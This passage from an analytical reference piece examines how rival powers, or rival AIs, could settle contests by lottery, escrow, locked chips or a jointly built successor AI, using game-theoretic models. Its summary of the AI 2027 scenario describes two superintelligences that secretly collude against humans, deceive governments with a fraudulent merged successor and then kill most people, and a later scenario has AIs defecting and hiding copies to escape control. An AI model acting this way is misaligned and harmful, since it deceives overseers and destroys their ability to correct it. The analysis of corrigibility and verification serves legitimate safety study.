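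The superintelligences then propose a way to stop. A successor called Consensus-1 will replace both AIs, and it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it together, along with its hardware. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces all the chips that run its old AI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that China does much the same. There is no draw, because Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two sides.

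In this scenario, the replacement could happen in stages without either side having to trust the other, because the further it goes, the less either side gains by breaking the deal. Suppose that each side has 100 units and has replaced 30 of them when one side breaks the deal. That side has 70 units left, and it faces all 100 of its rival's plus the 30 in its own country that already run the successor. Its chance of winning is 0.35, so a fight is worth 0.28 to it, compared with 0.4 at the start.

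The armies in Walter's civil wars became more vulnerable as they disarmed, but a data centre that has switched to the successor continues to defend the agreement, so it is safe to go first. If one side replaced 30 units and the other then attacked without having replaced any, the attacker's 100 units would still face 100.

If the successor had to decide by coin toss, it should wait until both sides have replaced at least 87.5 per cent of their units. On these figures, a loser with more than 12.5 of its 100 units still under its own control would fight.

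*AI 2027* applies the same reasoning to hidden data centres. Either side could easily keep some, but once the successor runs on most of a country's computers, it must obey the treaty and search for any data centres that country's government has hidden.

The deal in the scenario is nevertheless a fraud. Neither superintelligence shares its government's aims, and the two had already agreed to support each other against the humans. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that built it. People take the lack of trouble as a sign that it is safe, and in 2030 it kills most of them with biological weapons. The merger failed the governments because, unlike the AIs, they could not check what was being built.

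A later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), reuses Consensus-1 with three AIs. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States, and the other two are loyal to no one. The three secretly agree to divide outer space among themselves and design Consensus-1 to enforce both that bargain and a public treaty on AI.

This version pays more attention to the practical difficulties. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and these must be new chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies hope that undeclared computing power stays below 5 per cent of the total. Five per cent of the 200 units in the example is 10, which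 is below the safe limit of 12.5 even if one side has all of it. But the governments also need mass surveillance, because one of the AIs might be stockpiling biological weapons.

The second scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many countries' interests, but found problems with both. He does not know whether this reveals something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. He also says he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two scenarios are not independent evidence that rivals would end up merging.

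### Checking what the successor will do

Dai's case for merging depends on verification being easier while an AI is being built than afterwards. That is plausible for some kinds of program, because two builders can choose one that is simple enough for both to analyse, whereas someone who inspects an existing AI has to take it as it is. Computer scientists have proved that no single method can predict the behaviour of every possible program from its code, but the builders only need a method that works for the program they choose.

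Today's AI models are not programs of that kind, because their weights do not reveal how they will behave. *AI 2027* says that nobody can build a Consensus-1 today. It predicts that this will become easy once researchers can make superintelligent AIs reliably follow their developers' instructions, because the same methods would make an AI follow a treaty. That may be right, but building a Consensus-1 would then depend on solving that first problem, which nobody has done. In the later scenario, even the AIs that design Consensus-1 are "not entirely confident" that they have given it the goals they agreed on.

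Watching the construction also helps a party only if it understands what it sees. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the governments make their mistake partly because the AIs are far more intelligent than they are. A less capable party faces the same danger when it builds a successor with a more capable party, which could hide a flaw in it. The weaker party could insist on a design simple enough for it to check, but the successor might then be less capable, and the stronger party might prefer to risk a fight.

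An error would also be very hard to correct. The League of Nations could dismiss the commissioners who governed the Saar, but once both AIs have shut down, nobody is strong enough to dismiss their successor, which then has all 200 units and may have its own reasons to keep them. The rivals could store copies of themselves to restart if the successor misbehaved. But the loser could restart its copy too, so storing copies would bring back the residual capacity that the merger was meant to remove. They could reduce this risk by encrypting the copies so that opening them required both keys, and the winner could then refuse to use its key.

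### Owners who can correct their AI

Most AI agents have owners, who may want to keep the power to change them or switch them off. AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people do this. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) argues that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way.

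Suppose A's owners can correct A, and A wants to merge with B. If the owners could also correct the successor, they could order it to serve them even after losing the draw, so B would refuse to merge. If they could not, A would have moved all its resources beyond their control, which their power to correct A should prevent.

The owners could settle this by joining the deal. They might agree that the successor will accept a correction only when both sides' owners have signed it, much as a quorum of states might sign changes to the rules on AI chips. But after the draw, the losing owners could refuse to sign even the corrections the winners needed. If only the winners could correct the successor, they would have an AI that obeyed them and held everything both sides had owned. The losers could accept that in a lottery for a data centre, but they would be much less willing if the successor also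 controlled the weapons that protected them.

Dai's larger worry was competition. If AIs that merge easily outperform those that cannot, owners have a reason to give up the power to correct their AIs. He concluded that any method of making AI safe while keeping it competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. He left open whether AIs will find merging easy. If it is difficult or unreliable, correctable AIs lose little by staying separate.

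A merger could also leave people outside it worse off. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the laws that kept peace among the robots also protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. People who relied on those laws but were not party to the merger would have no say in what the successor did.

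### When only two are left

In his 2008 message, Dai considered minds that cannot merge by building a successor but can change their own goals. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined goals, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had really changed. Groups could then join with other groups in the same way. But Dai suspected that the process might stop when two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

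Joint construction is meant to avoid this difficulty by having the two builders check the machine themselves. They still need a site where neither can tamper with the work unseen, and on a planet with two powers every site might be under the influence of one of them. But the machine holds no power or resources until the transfers begin. If one side seized it before then, the other would lose only the effort of building it and whatever the first side learned about its plans from the machine.

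Two AIs that cannot build a successor could make themselves dependent on each other instead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, one AI secretly moves from its American developer to a Chinese one and joins forces with the AI there. They place copies of both throughout the company's work, so that neither can seize power alone. This arrangement needs no third party, but it lasts only while neither gains a decisive lead. When the two later have to deal with Elara-3, which might soon far surpass them, they turn to Consensus-1.

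States and companies cannot complete Dai's procedure, because it ends with the original parties shutting down, and the people in them will not do that. A government could replace every AI in its country with a joint successor and still have ministers, officers and engineers who wanted the old arrangement back. To restore it, they would have to build a new AI while the successor watched. How long they would need depends on how much of the country's industry and computing power the successor controls, and on whether they can still make chips without its knowledge.

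## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the seven cases, the joint successor and the blockchain contract differ most. The successor would leave the loser almost nothing to fight with, but nobody could force the successor to give anything back. The contract has no use for the coins it holds, but it can hold only ledger entries. The table gives the answers to the first section's five questions for each case. Iran made its deposits without a draw, and the last three rows describe proposals, not events.

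| Stake | Can it leave its owner? | Can the holder use it? | Does it keep its value? | What the loser keeps | How soon the loser could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins on a blockchain | Yes | No | Yes, while people trust the currency | Nothing that recovers the coins, short of an attack on the ledger | Hours |
| The Saar | Yes | Yes, because governing it meant using it | Yes | France's whole army | Days |
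| Armies | Weapons can; commanders and loyalty cannot | In Nepal, no; each side kept its own keys | Weapons do; the forces dissolve | Hidden weapons, experienced fighters | Minutes in Nepal, days or weeks in Angola |
| Iran's nuclear material | Uranium can; skills cannot | Yes, but Russia gained little from it | Yes | Stored centrifuges and the people who built them | About a year at first, later weeks |
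| AI chips | Their use can, if a lock holds | No, if the lock holds | No; about three to four years | Unlocked chips, trained models, engineers | From a day to years, depending on the lock |
| Model weights | Only if nobody ever had them all | Not with a single share of the key | No; a few months | Code, data, chips and know-how | 18 days to six months in the two-state example |
| Everything an AI controls | Yes, apart from hidden reserves | Yes, all of it | Yes | Hidden reserves; human owners who want the old order back | At once, if the reserve is large enough |

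Coins are the only stake that does well in every column. Other stakes that do well on one question tend to do badly on another.

### Five properties behind the answers

If a stake can be copied, the holder is as much of a problem as the owner. The holder could deliver an AI model to the winner and keep a copy, and the winner would never know whether it had sole control. Nobody can copy a rifle or a centrifuge, but owners can hide them or make more, so inspectors need a reliable starting count, which they lacked in Nepal and Iran.

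The loser keeps its knowledge in every case except, perhaps, the joint successor. How much this matters depends on what else is needed to use that knowledge. An agreement can restrict uranium or chips, but no monitor could have locked up every pressure cooker in Nepal that could be made into a bomb.

Separating use from possession helps more than any other property, because it protects against both the loser and the holder. Of the seven cases, only locked chips, coins and a divided model allow this separation. The Saar's commission had to use the territory to govern it, and the seals on Iran's centrifuges could reveal tampering but not prevent it.

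The decay that gives both sides reason to rush the draw also reduces the value of whatever the loser has kept back, so the winner has to guard against a hidden copy of a model for months rather than decades. The right to build the next model does not decay this way, and it is the more important prize. Forethought points out that escrow cannot hold wealth its owner does not have yet, and most of what rivals hope to gain from advanced AI does not exist yet.

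The remaining property is how much power a stake gives its holder, which was slight in the Saar and would be total for a joint successor.

### The holder's temptation

A holder that can use the stake has a reason to keep it. Let z be its chance of keeping the stake against the winner, u the share of the stake's value that it could enjoy, and F what it would lose by cheating, such as fees, reputation, a deposit of its own or its job. With d and k as before, it hands over the stake only if

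uz(1 − d) − k ≤ F.

In the data-centre example, z was 0.57 and u was 1, so F would have to be at least 0.41 of the stake's value. In three of the other cases, the holder had little to gain from keeping the stake. The League could not have held the Saar against Germany, so z was close to zero. Russia already had more uranium than it needed, so u was small. A device that can only sign licences has a u of zero. An ordinary escrow agent could spend the buyer's money, but it would face prison and lose its business, so F is large.

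A larger stake reduces the danger that the loser will fight but increases the danger that the holder will keep the stake. Suppose the total capability is 100 units, of which the stake accounts for some and the two rivals share the rest equally. If the stake is 10 units, the loser's chance of winning a fight is 0.45, and a holder with no strength of its own would have a 0.18 chance against the winner. If the stake is 80 units, the loser's chance falls to 0.10 and the holder's rises to 0.89. With no collateral or other penalty, the loser abides only if the stake is at least 87.5 units, and the holder hands it over only if the stake is at most about 3, so no stake meets both conditions. A lock or a large penalty has to restrain one of them.

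A holder that is locked out of using the stake can still sell it. In an even draw, each rival expects 0.5 of the stake's value, so it would pay up to almost half the stake's value to be certain of winning. Even if u is zero, F has to exceed that bribe. Forethought similarly argues that if a world police force is strong enough to be credible, capturing or influencing it becomes the contest that matters most. It proposes an impartial military run by AI systems that both sides design, whose motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check. Nobody can yet check the motives of a large AI model in that way.

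The rivals could divide the holder's job among several parties. If n parties hold keys and any m of them can release the stake, a thief needs m accomplices, and n − m + 1 refusals are enough to block a release. These two numbers add to n + 1, so with a fixed number of keyholders, each step that makes theft harder makes deadlock easier. In MacAskill's proposal, theft takes six accomplices and deadlock takes four refusals.

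More keyholders can reduce both risks if they decide independently. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of helping a thief and a 5 per cent chance of refusing a proper release. If any two of three can release the stake, each risk falls from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If all three must agree, the risk of theft falls to about 0.01 per cent, but the chance of a deadlock rises to 14 per cent. These figures would be far too optimistic if one rival could bribe or threaten several keyholders at once, and two great powers might struggle to find even three that neither could pressure.

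The rivals also have to decide what happens in a deadlock. Returning each deposit to its owner is a sensible default before the draw, but afterward it rewards the loser for causing the deadlock. The blockchain lottery avoids this by treating silence as a loss, which works only because the ledger records who stayed silent.

### Whether anyone can enforce the deal

The trouble with holders is part of a more general objection. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and make binding contracts will reach an efficient deal, whoever has the rights at the start. If this were true of politics, rulers would give up wasteful policies, because the people who suffered from them could pay the rulers to stop. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2003) argues that it is not true, because no outside body has the force to hold rulers to a bargain about how they will use their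 power later. A ruler who takes the money first can stay in office, and one who steps down first may never be paid.

An escrow agent able to enforce a draw between the two strongest powers would have to be stronger than either of them, and nobody could then make the agent keep its own promise.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, found that groups did better when the rules gave players more ways to commit themselves. This was true even when only some players had those options, and even when using them meant redistributing political power. The study supports the idea that enforcement is valuable, but the rules of the game enforced the players' commitments, while rival states have to find someone to enforce theirs.

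Several cases fit Acemoglu's argument well. Unarmed observers could not keep UNITA's generals in Angola's joint army, and nobody could hold the United States to its nuclear agreement with Iran. Mozambique's peace and the handover of the Saar had outside help, but in both cases the outsiders were stronger than at least one of the parties. These two cases therefore don't weaken the argument where it matters most, between rivals with no stronger power over them.

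France is a better counterexample, because nobody forced it to give up the Saar, which was worth much less to it than avoiding a war. Acemoglu's argument rules out an enforcer, but a deal can survive without one if the loser has little to gain by breaking it. Two powers that expect the winner to dominate the world afterwards would not meet that condition.

Locks and joint successors are meant to get around the argument by removing the need for anyone to enforce the deal later. Once a chip needs a licence to run, no official has to decide to punish its owner. This could work in principle, because the argument is about promises on how people will use power they still have. For now the argument holds, because states can probably defeat the best available casings and nobody knows how to build a successor that both sides could verify.

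Powell's article describes a related problem within each state. If winning a war would strengthen its hold on office, a faction that is in power but may lose it may reject a settlement that is better for the country as a whole. Suppose the leaders have an even chance of staying in power if they settle, but a 90 per cent chance if they fight and win, and whichever faction is out of power gets a tenth of the country's resources. With even odds of winning the war and d at 0.2, the leaders would want about a 66 per cent chance in the draw to settle, but the rival state would rather fight than grant more than 60 per cent. Both countries would gain from an even draw, but no odds would satisfy both the leaders and the rival state.

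### How large a step each side will risk

Making the deposits can start a war even if the holder is trustworthy, as disarming in stages could in the civil wars Walter studied. Powell gives a general condition for when a shift in power is too large. Let P be A's chance of winning a war, and suppose that complying with the deal would reduce it by Δ.

1. If A fights now, it expects P(1 − d).
2. If A goes along, B's chance rises to 1 − P + Δ, and B will then accept nothing less than (1 − P + Δ)(1 − d).
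3. The most that A can hope for is the remainder, (P − Δ)(1 − d) + d.
4. A therefore prefers to fight now if Δ(1 − d) > d, or

Δ > d ÷ (1 − d).

If d is 0.2, the limit is 0.25. A fights when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by avoiding war. The calculation assumes that both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present and that A can claim the entire saving. Powell shows that if the side gaining strength has all the bargaining power instead, a sudden shift of any size can cause war.

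The same condition applies when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose two equal rivals would each win 65 per cent of the time by attacking and 35 per cent if attacked. A side that negotiates gives the other the chance to strike first, which would shift the odds of winning by 30 percentage points, so neither can safely wait. Any deposit procedure that leaves weapons exposed on the road or soldiers crowded into undefended camps could create such an advantage.

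Powell's condition also covers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, which are his examples. In such cases, one concession may strengthen the rival and lead it to demand another. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem with two states, one of which proposes a new division of territory in each period while the other either accepts it or fights. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it already has. The two never fight as long as they can divide the territory as finely as they like, neither seeks risk, and the odds of winning change smoothly with each concession. The first state always limits its demand enough that the second prefers conceding to fighting.

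The peace can still be bad for the second state. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, a war would cost the second state as much as the whole territory yields in two periods, and each side values next period's income at nine tenths of this period's. The first state then takes 2 per cent of the territory in every period. If the second state started with half, it disappears after 25 periods without a war. If extra territory raises a side's chance of winning by less than one for one, almost any starting point leads to a stable balance, but if it raises it by more, the side that starts out larger takes all or almost all of the other's territory.

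In Fearon's model, war becomes possible when the odds of winning jump, for instance because one side gains the far bank of a river, or when the prize can be divided only into large pieces. A data centre's administrator rights are one such large piece. Escrow also differs from a concession because the deposit goes to a holder instead of the rival, so a well-designed series of small deposits need not strengthen anyone's next demand.

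This illustration is this reference's own, not Powell's or Fearon's. Two rivals have 100 units each, and a side's chance of winning is its share of the units that remain outside the deposit. Neither the holder nor the deposited units can fight.

- If A goes first, it can deposit up to about 67 units. It then has 33 units against 100, and its chance has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.
- B can match the deposit, which makes the two sides equal again at 33.
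- Two more rounds at the same rate take them to 11 and then to about 4 units each.

The figure of 67 is an upper limit because it assumes that A, after its deposit, still gets the best odds in the draw that B would accept, by then 40 per cent. If A expects the two to split the saving equally, it will deposit only 40 units at first.

Rounds of deposits alone can't safely bring both sides to zero. When both sides have almost nothing left, the one that deposits its final units first goes from a 0.5 chance of winning to none, however few units are involved. That drop is twice the limit, so the last step is safe only if the escrow holder can fight.

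Depositing in small steps reduces the force the holder needs, provided its guards cannot turn the deposited units to their own use. Suppose A has deposited everything and B still has some units. B could attack the holder or take part in an even draw. If d is 0.2, B prefers the draw as long as the guards have at least 60 per cent of B's remaining strength. With 4 units left, a guard of about 2.4 would be enough. If A had deposited all 100 units in one go, the guard would have needed 60.

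The rivals could skip the last step and hold the draw with 11 units each. Once the winner had collected the deposits, the loser would have 11 units out of 200 and would no longer have reason to attack. Between the draw and the delivery, though, the loser would still have an even chance of seizing the store. Soldiers and machines take days to move, so the holder would need a strong guard until they were delivered. A licence can reach the winner's chips in seconds, which gives the loser almost no time to attack.

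### Binding the loser without holding the stake

Even after a successful draw, the winner has to guard against a loser that still has some strength. Powell notes that this can itself be a reason for war, because a state may prefer to attack once if deterring its rival forever would cost more. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the price of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. If neither side gains much by attacking first, at least one prefers war when the two together spend a larger share of their resources on arms than a war would destroy, which is a fifth when d is 0.2.

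One way to avoid both the holder and the guard would be to change what the loser wants to do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research on AI agents with auditable instructions suggests such an approach. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs that each choose a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if talks fail. A program can depend on the other side's program. For example, one program demands everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half and fights if the two cannot agree. Before choosing a program, an AI can make partial commitments, such as handing its later decisions to a successor or writing strong rules of impartial bargaining into instructions that others can audit.

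For a draw, the AI would be instructed to give up the stake if it lost. An AI that reliably followed this instruction would not attack even if it was sure to win, so its residual capacity would not matter. However, its owners could still replace it after the draw. DiGiovanni also assumes, for simplicity, that all commitments are fully credible, so the model describes how bound agents would bargain but not how to bind them. If two AIs lock in incompatible demands, as the Center on Long-Term Risk warns they may, each falls back on its plan for a failed negotiation, which may be to fight.

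The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives reasons to doubt that inspection would be enough. Even if an AI redesigned itself so that others could read its intentions, it could have arranged something in the outside world beforehand. Simple automatic mechanisms are easier to check, but they cannot express complicated bargains, and according to the essay, unexpected events such as odd weather have set off false alarms in nuclear systems. This kind of mechanism suits a coin toss on a ledger, which has simple conditions, but not an agreement to respect someone else's control of a data centre for ten years.

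Forethought suggests a harsher form of self-binding, in which each side installs AI systems that would damage that side if it broke the deal. In the loser's formula, this is collateral that nobody has to hold. It could be much larger than any deposit, because a country could put at risk assets that it cannot deposit, such as its power grid. The other side would have to verify that the system works, and a malfunction could damage a country that had kept its word.

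The winner could also give the loser a share of the gains. Forethought imagines that the winner of a race between the United States and China would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and that each side values every tenfold increase equally. If each side had an even chance of winning, it would value a guaranteed 100 units as much as taking part in the race. On the same assumptions, a loser with an even chance of overturning the result would accept 1 per cent of the total not to try, and one with a 25 per cent chance would accept 0.1 per cent. Few winners would refuse to give up so little. If the loser wants control for its own sake, or values each extra unit as much as the last, it will ask for far more.

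Payment moves the commitment problem from the loser to the winner, who can stop paying. On the data-centre figures, a loser with a 0.3 chance of winning a fight accepts payments worth at least 0.19 of the stake, and the winner would pay up to 0.49 to avoid the fight. Once the loser's chance falls below about 0.06, the loser no longer gains by attacking, so the winner has no reason to keep paying. Escrow works by pushing the loser's chance below that limit, whereas payments last only if it stays above. An agreement that combined the two would have to leave the loser strong enough to insist on the payments but too weak to gain by fighting for the whole stake.

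Under Forethought's proposal for great powers, both sides would grow in proportion, so that neither could ever crush the other, and each would retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both are patient. Forethought compares the proposal to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. Forethought also concedes that one side might secretly build up the technology it needs to break away. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that good behaviour while the stakes are small is weak evidence of good behaviour later, when one victory could end the contest.

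A shorter agreement would limit what each side risks. Forethought compares a deal covering only the next 20 years or so to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years. But the side that is stronger at renewal will demand better terms, so both have reason to race as the date approaches. The two sides also gain more in total from an early deal. In Forethought's example, they gain 9,800 of the 10,000 units by agreeing at even odds, but only 879 once one side has a 99 per cent chance of winning.

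Powell's limit also applies to payments. If the loser has a 0.3 chance of winning a fight today and expects the winner's new AI to reduce it to zero in one jump, the drop is larger than 0.25, and the loser does better to attack at once than to wait for payments that may stop. The winner could slow its own growth or pay most of the loser's share at the start, but the loser could use anything it receives early to fight.
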